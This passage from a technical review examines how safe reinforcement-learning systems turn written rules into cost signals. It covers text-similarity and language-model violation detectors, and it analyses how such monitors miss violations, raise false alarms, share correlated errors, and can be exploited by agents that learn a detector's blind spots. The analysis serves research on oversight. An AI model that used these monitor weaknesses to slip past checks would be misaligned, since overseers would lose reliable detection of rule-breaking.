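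| Cells judged correctly by the baseline | 95.86% | 65.49% | 91.36% |
| Wrong cells in a view of 49 | about 2 | about 9 | about 4 |
| Mean squared error of the budget | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

The neural network barely beats word counts on budgetary and sequential rules. Relational rules, which also forbid the area around each hazard, are harder for both methods.

Accuracy figures don't separate missed hazards from false alarms. But the interpreter does rank cells well. It gave a randomly chosen forbidden cell a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time for budgetary rules, 91% for relational rules and 97% for sequential rules. A designer more worried about misses could therefore mark cells as forbidden at a lower probability and accept some extra false alarms.

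The mean squared error of 0.21 in the budget is equally hard to interpret. The typical prediction could be off by about half a visit, which rounding would often correct. But reading "never" as "five times" gives a squared error of 25, so an interpreter that misread fewer than 1% of rules this way and got the rest exactly right would also score 0.21.

*SRL NLC Report*, an undated student reproduction, replaced the LSTM with a Transformer, a newer type of language network, and reached about 91% accuracy. Its rules came from a fixed set of phrases instead of crowd workers, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the original result.

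### Violations with predicted and true maps

The 2020 results allow a rough estimate of how much harm the interpreter's errors did. For budgetary rules, Yang and colleagues tested POLCO with the interpreter's predictions and, in a separate experiment, with the true cost maps and budgets. Excess violations are the average number of violations per episode minus the budget, so a negative number means the agent stayed below its limit on average.

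| Budget | Reward, predicted | Excess violations, predicted | Reward, true | Excess violations, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | −1.1 | 5.5 | −0.9 |

When the rule allowed no visits, the agent still broke it 1.5 times per episode, even with a perfect interpreter. Misreadings seem to account for only about 0.4 of the 1.9 violations, and most of the rest must come from the policy or its training. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

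The gap may also understate the harm. The 2020 version, unlike the 2021 version, describes the agent as collecting its costs from the environment. If so, the interpreter's errors affected the policy's inputs but not the costs it trained on. Training on predicted costs would not have penalized the policy for entering the cells the interpreter missed.

An average increase of 0.4 could also come from a few complete failures. The same policy network, trained to ignore costs, broke the zero-visit rules 8.0 times per episode. If the interpreter misread one rule in 16 so badly that the agent broke it that often, and read the others perfectly, the average would rise from 1.5 to about 1.9.

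Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the policy's input to see which ones mattered. Without the cost map, excess violations at a budget of zero rose from 1.5 to 2.5, and the reward fell from 5.4 to 3.9. This experiment used true maps and true budgets throughout, so it measures how much the policy benefits from a correct map, not how often the interpreter's map is wrong. It also doesn't reproduce the effect of a missed hazard, because the policy without a cost map still received a correct count of its violations, and a missed hazard makes that count wrong too.

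Results differed under relational rules, where POLCO committed no excess violations but earned only 1.1 points. The network that ignored costs earned 5.1 and broke the rules 17.3 times per episode. POLCO's policy looks overly cautious, and false alarms may be part of the cause, since the interpreter was least accurate on these rules. But the rules may also leave the agent little room to move. On open ground, a rule to stay more than three steps from grass forbids 25 cells around a single grass cell, out of only 121 inside the grid's walls. A run with true relational maps would separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues ran that comparison only for budgetary rules.

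They also moved the trained agents to Lavawall, a map whose only hazard is lava. With a budget of 4, POLCO went from 1.1 violations below its limit to 1.8 above it. Lavawall is much more dangerous than HazardWorld. At a budget of zero, the network that ignored costs committed 54.7 violations there, compared with 8.0 in HazardWorld. The extra violations may therefore be due more to the harder map than to any misreading of the rules.

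## Text similarity as a violation detector, in one agent and in teams

POLCO's interpreter learned from true cost maps, which exist only where somebody has already written the cost function. To avoid needing these maps, Lou and colleagues describe the agent's situation in words and measure how close that description is in meaning to the rule. They tested their method on a version of the HazardWorld grid and on a simulated robot that drives to a goal past four kinds of hazard. Each task came with 20 written rules, each telling the agent to avoid one kind of hazard.

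### From a sentence to a similarity score

The interpreter predicts a cost in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5, a language model, condenses the rule into a short, plain sentence.
2. An encoder turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A program called the descriptor examines the observation and the action and fills in a sentence template, which yields something like "The agent is on a lava tile". The encoder embeds this sentence too.
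4. The interpreter compares the two embeddings and predicts a cost of 1 if their similarity exceeds a threshold T.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

$$\cos(h_c, h_o) = \frac{h_c \cdot h_o}{\lVert h_c\rVert\,\lVert h_o\rVert}, \qquad \hat c = 1 \ \text{ if } \cos(h_c,h_o) > T, \ \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

h_c stands for the rule and h_o for the scene. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Lou and colleagues set T to 0.4 on the grid and 0.55 for the robot.

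They fine-tuned (further trained) a ready-made encoder on pairs of condensed rules. The target similarity was 1 for two rules that forbid the same thing and 0 for two that don't. Ten rounds with 128 pairs each were enough to make the encoder distinguish a lava rule from a water rule more clearly. But the pairs contain no scenes, so this training includes no examples of violations.

### Where to set the threshold

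Raising T removes flags, so there are fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. The table gives invented similarity scores for two wordings of the same rule.

| Scene | "Do not walk on lava" | "Molten rock will burn you" | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a lava tile | 0.74 | 0.46 | yes |
| Next to a lava tile | 0.62 | 0.41 | no |
| On a water tile | 0.35 | 0.30 | no |
| On clear ground | 0.15 | 0.12 | no |

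With T at 0.4, the interpreter detects the violation under both wordings but also flags the tile next to the lava. At 0.25 it flags water as well. At 0.65 it makes no errors with the first wording but misses the lava with the second, so an agent given the second rule crosses lava without a recorded violation. Each wording has a threshold that would produce no errors, but no single threshold does so for both.

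Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this problem in software that compares two texts by cosine similarity and acts when the score crosses a fixed cutoff. The best cutoffs for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type, and the software was checking whether two texts meant the same thing, which is easier than using similarity to check a scene against a rule.

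Condensing helps because it rewrites differently worded rules in similar words, which brings their best thresholds closer together. Choosing a good T still requires some scenes whose correct labels are known, so a method that trains without true costs may need a few true costs to set T.

### Why similarity is not violation

Cosine similarity measures how much two sentences have in common, but a violation depends on a particular relation between the agent and the thing the rule names. For example, "The agent is next to a lava tile" and "The agent is on a lava tile" differ by only two words, but only the second describes a violation of a rule against touching lava.

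Small words that reverse a sentence's meaning often barely change its embedding. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get a high similarity score. Frias tested a guard meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. It gave "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", each followed by the same condition, a similarity of 0.96 and approved the change. In total, it approved all 56 harmful changes and all 15 harmless rewrites. Other encoders did better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase closer in 79% to 90% of comparisons. Embeddings therefore capture some of the difference in meaning, but a single similarity cutoff loses much of it.

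Rules that mention permitted things cause a related error. Wang, Fang and colleagues introduced LaMaSafe, a benchmark for teams of agents, in a 2024 preprint and later revised it for *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2026). All 83 grid rules in the preprint forbid water and permit lava and grass, as in "Lava and grass are fine, but water is off-limits". An agent standing on lava obeys this rule, but its scene description and the rule both contain the word "lava". If the condensing step shortens the rule to "Avoid water", the overlap disappears.

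Lou and colleagues' detector can still work well because the descriptor determines what each scene description mentions. If it mentions lava only when the agent stands on lava, then every description that mentions lava describes a violation of a lava rule, and similarity of topic is enough to detect it. The descriptor finds the hazard, which POLCO's interpreter had to learn to do, and the encoder only has to match words. The approach cannot detect violations of rules that allow two visits or take effect after some event, because it judges each scene separately and keeps no count.

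### The detector's errors and the policies it produced

On the grid with randomly scattered hazards, fine-tuning raised precision from 87.4% to 89.8% and recall from 86.6% to 98.0%. For every 1,000 real violations, the encoder missed 134 before fine-tuning and 20 after, while false alarms fell only from about 125 to about 111.

Templates produce few distinct sentences, so the same rule and scene get the same score on every visit, and an agent can learn to exploit a miss. But the fine-tuned interpreter probably didn't miss every violation of any one rule. If each of the 20 rules accounted for the same number of violations, that would have limited recall to 95%, and its recall was 98%.

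To test the condensing step, Lou and colleagues used a layout called *longpath*, in which lava fills the grid except for one winding safe path. Agents broke their rule 3.2 times per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 times without it, and earned similar reward in both cases. Both figures probably understate the violations under lava rules, because an agent cannot break a rule about water or grass in a layout that has neither. If a third of the episodes had a lava rule, their averages would be about 9.6 and 20.4.

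When Lou and colleagues replaced the encoder with an LSTM, the older type of network that POLCO uses, the cost predictions were so poor that training collapsed. The LSTM had the same training on pairs of rules but had not been pretrained on a large body of text. When they supplied true costs and used the LSTM only to signal to the policy which rule applied, the agent did very well. Distinguishing 20 rules from each other is evidently much easier than matching a rule to a description of a scene.

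In some tasks, agents trained on predicted costs broke the rules less often than agents trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the interpreter mistook risky but permitted actions, such as walking along the edge of a hazard, for violations, and that the agents learned to keep their distance. If so, these false alarms helped in the same way as the one beside the lava in the earlier small-grid example. This explanation is plausible, but they did not count false alarms near hazards, and with four runs per method some of the difference may be chance. Training with a multiplier can also end above or below the budget even when every cost is correct.

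Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that agents using their interpreter occasionally outperformed agents with true costs. They guessed that the interpreter may have made the opposite error, accepting some dangerous but rewarding actions. Neither group reports a measurement to support its guess. Lou and colleagues' explanation could be tested by training an agent on true costs with every hazard enlarged by one cell. If that agent became as safe as the agents trained on predicted costs, the explanation would look much stronger.

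False alarms don't necessarily make an agent stop, either. On Lou and colleagues' grid, an episode ends early if the agent collects all three objects. An agent that incurs a false cost on every tile can reduce its total cost by finishing quickly, while standing still would incur the cost for all 300 steps. Lou and colleagues noticed that agents trained with costs on the random layout hurried for this reason and earned more reward than agents that ignored the rules. The robot can't reduce its total cost by finishing early because its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

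### Asking a language model for the verdict

A simpler design would show a language model the rule and the scene and ask whether the agent has broken the rule. Lou and colleagues tried this on *longpath* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old. Of all the methods compared, agents trained on GPT-3.5's answers earned the least reward and broke the rules the most. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and agents trained on its answers learned to behave safely, but they still did worse than agents trained on text similarity.

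More recent tests mostly concern software agents, but the task has the same form: a written rule, a description of what happened, and a verdict. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, collected about 60,000 pairs of a rule and a record of an agent's actions on a website, 42.4% of them violations. They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Together with the share of violations, these two numbers determine how many violations each model missed. If e is the share of wrong verdicts and F is the F1 score, the share of all pairs that the model correctly flags is

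$$\frac{F\,e}{2\,(1-F)} .$$

The last two columns below follow from this formula, assuming that violations are as common in the test pairs as in the whole collection.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations missed | Permitted cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60.7% | about 82% | about 8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.0% | about 58% | about 11% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 61.8% | about 8% | about 61% |
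| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 90.5% | about 11% | about 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | about 21% | about 2% |
| Wen and colleagues' own model, 4 billion | 90.1% | about 18% | about 4% |

The first and third models have almost the same accuracy, but as interpreters, the first would let an agent break most rules unnoticed, while the third would forbid most of what the rules permit. Training on the task helped more than size alone, since Wen and colleagues' model started as the small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Most of its remaining errors were missed violations, often involving rules about running totals or details that the text description had left out. Differences among the top three models mean little, because people who relabelled 287 of the pairs agreed with the official labels only 89.8% of the time.

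Stronger models also miss violations. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on three sets of written criteria. Its recall was 77.9% on the first, 75.5% on regulations that a rival model had not been trained on, and 86.1% on real phone calls. Its precision on the calls was only 60.2%, so about four in ten of its flags were wrong. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), GPT-5 enforced a rule against using outside knowledge and flagged only 14 of the 79 texts that broke it, along with none of the 220 that followed it. Training an agent on such verdicts would not make it overcautious, but would give it little reason to avoid violations.

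Giving a language model more information doesn't always help it detect violations. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini-3-Flash full transcripts of agents' work and the source code of the program that graded them. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program caught by matching the agents' commands against fixed rules. When it was also given the complete logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. For a rule as simple as "do not enter this cell", a few lines of code are more reliable than a language model, provided somebody knows which cell the rule means. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

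### SMALL: a similarity score times a verdict

SMALL, the system that Wang and colleagues built for teams of agents, uses both signals. It condenses and embeds the rule much as Lou and colleagues do, and embeds a description of each agent's surroundings. A second language model answers whether that agent has broken the rule. The predicted cost for agent i is

$$\hat c_i = v_i \cdot \max(0,\, s_i),$$

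where v is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and s is a score based on cosine similarity. A scene next to lava may score high on similarity, but it costs nothing if the verdict is "no".

The 2026 version of LaMaSafe has three environments. Two agents look for coloured balls on a grid, simulated robots drive or walk to goals past blue circles and green cubes, and five cars share a motorway with other traffic under rules from the UK Highway Code. In all three, SMALL's agents broke the rules much less than agents that received the rules as input but trained on reward alone. On the motorway, SMALL's agents earned 10% to 15% less reward in some cases.

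Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system in one setting, where two four-legged robots cross an easy course. Each figure is an average over three runs with different random seeds, followed by its spread. Cost is the number of real violations, and the agents never received this number during training.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| Without the verdict v | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
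| Without the language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
| Without fine-tuning the encoder | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| Without the descriptor | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
| No cost at all (baseline) | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| Random numbers as the rule's embedding | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |

With three runs, only some of these differences are reliable. If the spreads are standard deviations, the full system's cost is about five standard errors below the baseline's. The gap between 5.8 and 10.8 is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance, and 5.8 and 4.8 are indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues also don't explain the reward scale. They define the robots' reward as minus the distance to the goal, which cannot exceed zero, but every reward in the table is positive.

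Without the verdict, the agents earned less than half as much reward and were not measurably safer, a clear case of a timid policy. The likely cause is that similarity alone assigns some cost to almost every scene. A description that mentions a blue circle three metres away is closer to the rule than one that mentions no circle, so a robot can lower its predicted cost by staying away from circles it was never going to touch. A cost that was the same everywhere would not change the robot's preferences in an episode of fixed length. Lou and colleagues' threshold sets low similarity scores to zero, but SMALL has no threshold.

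The row "without the language model" is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe it as removing the verdict model and relying on the encoder alone. That sounds like the same change as removing v, but it had the opposite results, high reward and more violations. The 2024 preprint labels this row "w/o Decoder", and there the decoder language model also condenses the rule. Perhaps this version also lost the condensing step, so the system compared the scene with the original, wordy rule. This is a guess, but it would fit Lou and colleagues' finding that violations doubled without condensing.

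Replacing the rule's embedding with random numbers made the agents less safe than the baseline. Two unrelated vectors with several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so s is close to zero. Half the time s is negative and is set to exactly zero. Even a correct "yes" then produces almost no cost. This explains why the agents ignored the rule, but not why they broke it more often than agents with no cost. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents cannot avoid violations without meaningful information about the rule, and that the random numbers slightly raised the reward by encouraging exploration.

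The same multiplication weakens the penalty for real violations that score low. Suppose an indirectly worded rule gives s = 0.3 when an agent steps on a forbidden tile. On the lava grid from earlier, the multiplier would take about 440 episodes to make the agent change route, compared with 40 at a cost of 1. In the 2024 settings, the multiplier apparently starts at 0.78 and has a step size of 0.00001, so it would hardly compensate for a low score, since an episode with 10 units of excess cost raises it by only 0.0001.

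Similarity is also a poor measure of severity. On the LaMaSafe motorway, a crash has a true cost of 5 and breaking a traffic rule has a true cost of 1. A score based on cosine similarity measures how relevant a scene is to the rule, so a crash and a careless lane change may receive the same predicted cost.

In teams, errors also spread between agents, because SMALL adds up the predicted costs of all agents and applies one multiplier to the sum. False alarms on one robot's route therefore raise the penalty for its partner too, and the partner may abandon a route that triggered only occasional false alarms. If the budget is above zero, violations that the interpreter misses for one robot leave more of the shared budget for the other.

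### Combining two detectors

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of violations and falsely flag 10% of permitted steps, and that their errors are independent. If the interpreter assigns a cost only when both flag a step, it misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of violations and falsely penalizes 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of permitted steps. If it assigns a cost when either one flags a step, it misses only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of violations but falsely penalizes 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of permitted steps.

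In an episode of 1,000 steps with 20 violations, one detector alone would miss 1 violation and raise 98 false alarms. Requiring both detectors to flag a step gives about 2 misses and 10 false alarms, while accepting a flag from either gives almost no misses and about 186 false alarms. Requiring both suits a designer who worries that the agent will be too cautious, and accepting either suits one who worries that it will be unsafe.

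Detectors that make the same mistakes gain less from being combined. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two detectors each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability

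$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p).$$

The table applies a correlation of 0.56 to the same two detectors, for misses and false alarms alike.

| | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 9.75% | 7.1% | 1% | 6.0% |
| Either may flag | 0.25% | 2.9% | 19% | 14.0% |

Requiring both detectors to flag a violation now removes fewer than half of the false alarms instead of nine in ten, and accepting a flag from either leaves almost 12 times as many misses as predicted under independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that correlation hardly differed between pairs from the same company and pairs from different ones, but it was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small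 open one. Pairing detectors of different kinds therefore looks more promising than pairing two of the best.

SMALL uses two different kinds of signal, text similarity and a language model's yes-or-no verdict, but the verdict almost alone determines whether a step has a cost. Any similarity above zero lets a "yes" through, and two sentences about the same small world seldom score below zero. Similarity mainly affects the size of the cost. If the verdict is "no" for a real violation, no similarity score can correct it. In the 2026 version, the verdict model is Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a seventh as many parameters as the Qwen3 model that missed more than half of the violations in Wen and colleagues' test. SMALL's verdicts may be far more accurate, since a one-sentence scene is much easier to judge than a record of a web session, but Wang and colleagues do not report the verdicts' precision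 or recall.

### Hazards that the scene description leaves out

Both signals in SMALL depend on the same description of the scene. If the description omits a hazard, the similarity score and the verdict both miss it, whether the interpreter requires one flag or two. Suppose 3% of violations involve something the description template leaves out. Accepting a flag from either of the two otherwise independent detectors would then miss about 3.2% of violations instead of 0.25%, and adding more detectors that used the same description could not reduce the miss rate below 3%.

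The grid descriptor in the 2024 preprint has a gap of this kind. It has four sentence patterns, for an agent on a safe tile, on a hazard, next to a hazard or next to a ball, and none of them mentions the other robot. But all 83 grid rules also prohibit collisions between robots, and the true cost counts a collision whenever two robots occupy the same cell. An interpreter that reads only these sentences can only guess whether a collision has occurred.

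A template can cause false alarms too. The pattern for an agent on a hazard ends with "Hazard detected!", whichever hazard it is. An agent on lava gets this warning even when the rule permits lava, and a small language model judging whether the agent broke a rule may well answer "yes" because of it.

The condensing step can lose a hazard before any scene description exists. In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues instruct the language model to align each rule with the environment's templates. This helps with some of the benchmark's stranger rules, such as "Keep away from the mirrors of the heavens", which forbids blue circles. But if a rule concerns something the templates don't cover, the model may drop it or turn it into a rule about something else.

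Wang and colleagues call their descriptor hand-engineered and brittle, and propose replacing it with a model that links images and other raw observations to language. Until it is replaced, someone has to decide in advance which objects and relations its sentences will mention. A hand-written descriptor therefore has the same weakness as a hand-written cost function. Under the rule "keep away from anything that could damage you", an object that no template mentions carries no cost.

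## Judging whole trajectories: when an accurate detector still leaves violations

Under the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", neither lava nor grass is forbidden on its own, so Lou and colleagues' detector, which keeps no history, cannot judge whether the agent has broken it. Under another rule, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, regains 1 for each step on water, and must not die. After six steps on lava it has 2 points left, so a seventh kills it.

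Checking the first rule requires tracking only whether the agent has touched lava, and checking the second requires tracking only how many health points it has left. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tracks such facts exactly with a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and moves between them as events occur. The lava-and-grass rule needs three states: lava not yet touched, lava touched, and rule broken. The health rule needs 21, one for each number from 0 to 20, if water cannot raise the total above 20. But an engineer has to write an automaton for each rule, plus the code that turns observations into events. Dong and colleagues' Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) instead learns to judge such rules from examples.

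### Comparing a rule with the trajectory so far

TTCT applies text similarity to histories. After each step, a transformer encodes all the observations and actions so far as one embedding of 512 numbers, and BERT, an older language model, encodes the rule as another. TTCT predicts a violation if the similarity between the two embeddings reaches a threshold β. The trajectory's embedding therefore has to contain whatever an automaton would have stored, such as the remaining health points.

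The training data come from an agent that acts at random. A hand-written program examines each trajectory and describes it in template sentences, producing pairs of a trajectory and a rule it breaks. Someone therefore still has to program what counts as a violation of each kind of rule, though only once, when preparing the data.

Each trajectory used to train TTCT stops at the step where it first breaks its rule. Training moves the trajectory's embedding closer to the rules it breaks and further from the others. A second training goal compares steps within the trajectory, so that the embedding at the last step is closer to the rule than the embeddings at earlier steps. Without it, TTCT might learn only that a trajectory involves lava and grass, and flag it before the agent had broken any rule.

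### The threshold and the detector's errors

Dong and colleagues chose the threshold β from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the share of permitted trajectories wrongly flagged, with one point for each threshold. Suppose four trajectories that break a rule score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five that obey it score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 catches three of the four violations and flags no permitted trajectories. Lowering it to 0.35 catches the fourth violation but also flags two of the five permitted trajectories.

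The area under the curve measures how well the detector ranks cases, whatever the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted case. In the example, the violation scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the area is 0.9. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

TTCT's area was 0.98. At the threshold that Dong and colleagues judged best, its accuracy was 0.98, its recall 0.9824 and its precision 0.8079. These figures imply that about 80 of every 1,000 test cases were violations, and that TTCT missed one or two of them. It also wrongly flagged about 19 of the 920 permitted cases, which is only 2% of those cases but about a fifth of all flags.

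The test was also easier than the detector's actual job. It compared each trajectory in a batch with each rule in the batch, so most of the permitted cases paired a trajectory with an unrelated rule. During policy training, TTCT has to judge one growing trajectory against the same rule after every step, and to flag the ninth touch of lava but not the eighth. If each permitted step had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, 87% of violation-free episodes of 100 steps would contain at least one false flag. The real figure is probably much lower, because consecutive judgements tend to agree when they share nearly all their history.

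### Charging for steps that the rule permits

Even perfect detection leaves the agent with little to learn from. Under the lava-and-grass rule, the cost arrives when the agent steps on grass, perhaps 30 steps after the lava that made grass forbidden. The agent needs many episodes to connect the two. TTCT's second component therefore spreads smaller costs over the steps before a violation:

$$\hat c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the similarity is at least } \beta,\\ g_t & \text{otherwise, with } 0 < g_t < 1. \end{cases}$$

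The graded cost g depends on the rule and the trajectory so far. Dong and colleagues show how it behaves in three examples:

- Under the lava-and-grass rule, stepping on lava received a fairly large cost, although the rule allows it. Later steps across bare floor received small costs that rose as the agent approached grass.
- Under a rule against touching lava more than eight times, the eighth touch, which is still allowed, cost more than any earlier one.
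- Under the health rule, lava cost more than grass, and both cost more as the agent came closer to dying.

Strictly speaking, all these steps are false alarms, though deliberate ones. The precision of 0.8079 doesn't count them because it covers only the detector's yes-or-no classifications. Since g is never exactly zero, every permitted step has some cost, so with a budget of zero the multiplier would never stop rising.

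Assigning costs to permitted steps can make an agent avoid routes that the rule allows. If the earlier small lava grid uses the lava-and-grass rule and neither route has grass, the short route over lava becomes legal and returns 6, while the clear route returns 2. If the lava has a graded cost of 0.3 and the clear route's cost is negligible, the agent switches to the clear route once the multiplier passes about 13.3. Violations on other maps could push the multiplier that high.

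Quint and colleagues use a graded cost that the agent can earn back. They give each state of the automaton a danger score Φ, which is higher the sooner that state tends to lead to a violation. Leaving out discounting, the extra cost of a step is proportional to

$$\Phi(q_t) - \Phi(q_{t-1}),$$

where q is the automaton's state. An agent whose danger score goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and back to 0.1 pays for the approach and gets the same amount back when it retreats. The aim is to warn the agent early without changing which policy is best. In their robot experiments, though, this extra cost improved the balance between reward and violations only when the penalty on cost was small.

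It is also unclear how well TTCT's graded costs reflect real danger. One part of the component predicts a total cost from the rule's text alone, another predicts the cost of each step, and training makes the steps add up to the total. This calculation uses no outside labels, and predicting almost zero everywhere would satisfy it. The three examples look sensible, but three are too few to settle the question. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) instead ties the cost of each step to real judgements. It uses no written rules and learns from labels that accept or reject whole trajectories. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted chance that the trajectory is still acceptable. For example, factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45. A step that is as common in accepted trajectories as in rejected ones gets a factor near 1, and so almost no cost.

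### What the trained policies did

Dong and colleagues tested TTCT on a version of the HazardWorld grid and on a simulated robot that drives to a goal. An episode ended as soon as the agent broke its rule, so the figures below are the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the standard deviation. PPO-Lagrangian uses the simple multiplier update, and CPPO-PID uses the more responsive one by Stooke and colleagues. FOCOPS first finds an ideal policy update within the cost limit, then fits the policy network to it.

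| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT without graded cost | Full TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.28 ± 0.08 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 0.28 ± 0.03 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.20 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 ± 0.20 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
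| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |

Agents with no constraint broke the rule in 88% of episodes on the grid and 32% with the robot.

On the grid with PPO-Lagrangian, agents trained with full TTCT had a violation rate of 0.28, less than half the 0.61 of agents trained on the true cost. Better labels cannot explain this, because the true cost has no wrong labels. Removing the graded cost raised the rate to 0.56, close to the true cost's rate. This should not have affected the detector, since training the graded cost doesn't alter the encoders. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the extra feedback before violations. The agents lost almost no reward by violating less often, earning 2.70 with full TTCT, compared with 2.71 with the true cost and 2.57 without the graded cost.

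The graded cost reduced violations in five of the six rows. The exception is FOCOPS on the grid, where violations were 0.48 with full TTCT and 0.43 without the graded cost. That difference is small compared with the spread of 0.20, and the agents without the graded cost earned about half as much reward (0.79 against 1.52), so they may have broken fewer rules partly because they did less. The robot results also suggest that the detector's labels were not always as good as true ones. With PPO-Lagrangian and no graded cost, the robot earned −0.62, compared with 0.22 under the true cost, and broke its rule somewhat more often.

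Graded costs make the feedback more frequent, but they also increase the total cost, which raises the multiplier, so part of the benefit might come from a heavier penalty. Dong and colleagues did not train an agent on the true cost plus the same graded costs, which would have shown how much the detector's errors matter. They also did not train one on a larger true cost, which would have shown the effect of the penalty alone.

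*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) provides some evidence that frequency matters more. In its experiments, two established algorithms trained simulated robots on exact costs, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the robots kept breaking the rule even with a budget of zero. Setting the budget below zero, which demands more safety than is possible, made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian. Assigning a cost to every step towards the nearest hazard brought its violations close to zero while it still earned a satisfactory reward. The other algorithm, constrained policy optimization, also became safe with this cost but lost much of its reward.

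### Why high recall does not limit violations

Recall doesn't depend on how many violations there are. If an agent breaks its rule in every episode and the detector flags every violation, recall is 100%. The true cost also missed no violations, yet agents trained on it with PPO-Lagrangian on the grid broke the rule in 61% of episodes.

The published figures also don't show how many of full TTCT's remaining violations were due to misses. The trained PPO-Lagrangian agents broke the rule in 28% of episodes on the grid. If TTCT's recall of 98.24% also held for these agents, misses would account for violations in only about 0.5% of all episodes. But recall can be much lower on the trained policy's own path, as it was on the lava grid. Running the final policies and counting how many of their real violations TTCT flags would show whether misses are the cause. If it flags nearly all of them, the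 remaining problem lies in policy training, and a better detector would help little. If it misses many, the detector needs correcting on the agent's own trajectories. TTCT's detector stays fixed during policy training, whereas Low and colleagues keep collecting labels on trajectories from the current policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* points out that most researchers judge learned costs by their accuracy alone. Even perfect classification may not be enough when the budget limits an average. Suppose the budget is 20, nine trajectories in ten have a true cost of 15, and the tenth has a cost of 100. The policy violates its constraint because the average is 23.5. A cost model that predicts 15 for the nine and 25 for the tenth correctly classifies every trajectory as below or above 20, but its average prediction is only 16, so the multiplier falls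 when it should rise. In an experiment on a robot task with a budget of 20, a policy trained with a standard cost model, learned from comparisons between trajectories, had an average true cost of 26.97. Training the model to place unsafe trajectories further above the limit reduced this to 18.50.

A correct signal can also be a poor training signal if its values are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model learned from reward models of varying accuracy. One reward model ranked every answer correctly but gave them all similar scores, and it trained the language model less effectively than some less accurate ones did. The experiment concerned rewards rather than costs, but it matches the pattern in TTCT's results, where a signal that assigned costs to permitted steps produced safer policies than the exact signal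 did.

### Longer episodes and a new map

On the grid, TTCT's detector at first became more accurate as trajectories grew longer, then slightly less accurate, as mentioned earlier. Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to the transformer's difficulty in summarising a long history. This may matter more as training succeeds. Episodes end at the first violation, so an agent that learns to avoid violations can produce longer trajectories, on which the detector is less accurate. An automaton does not have this problem, because "lava touched" remains the same state however many steps follow.

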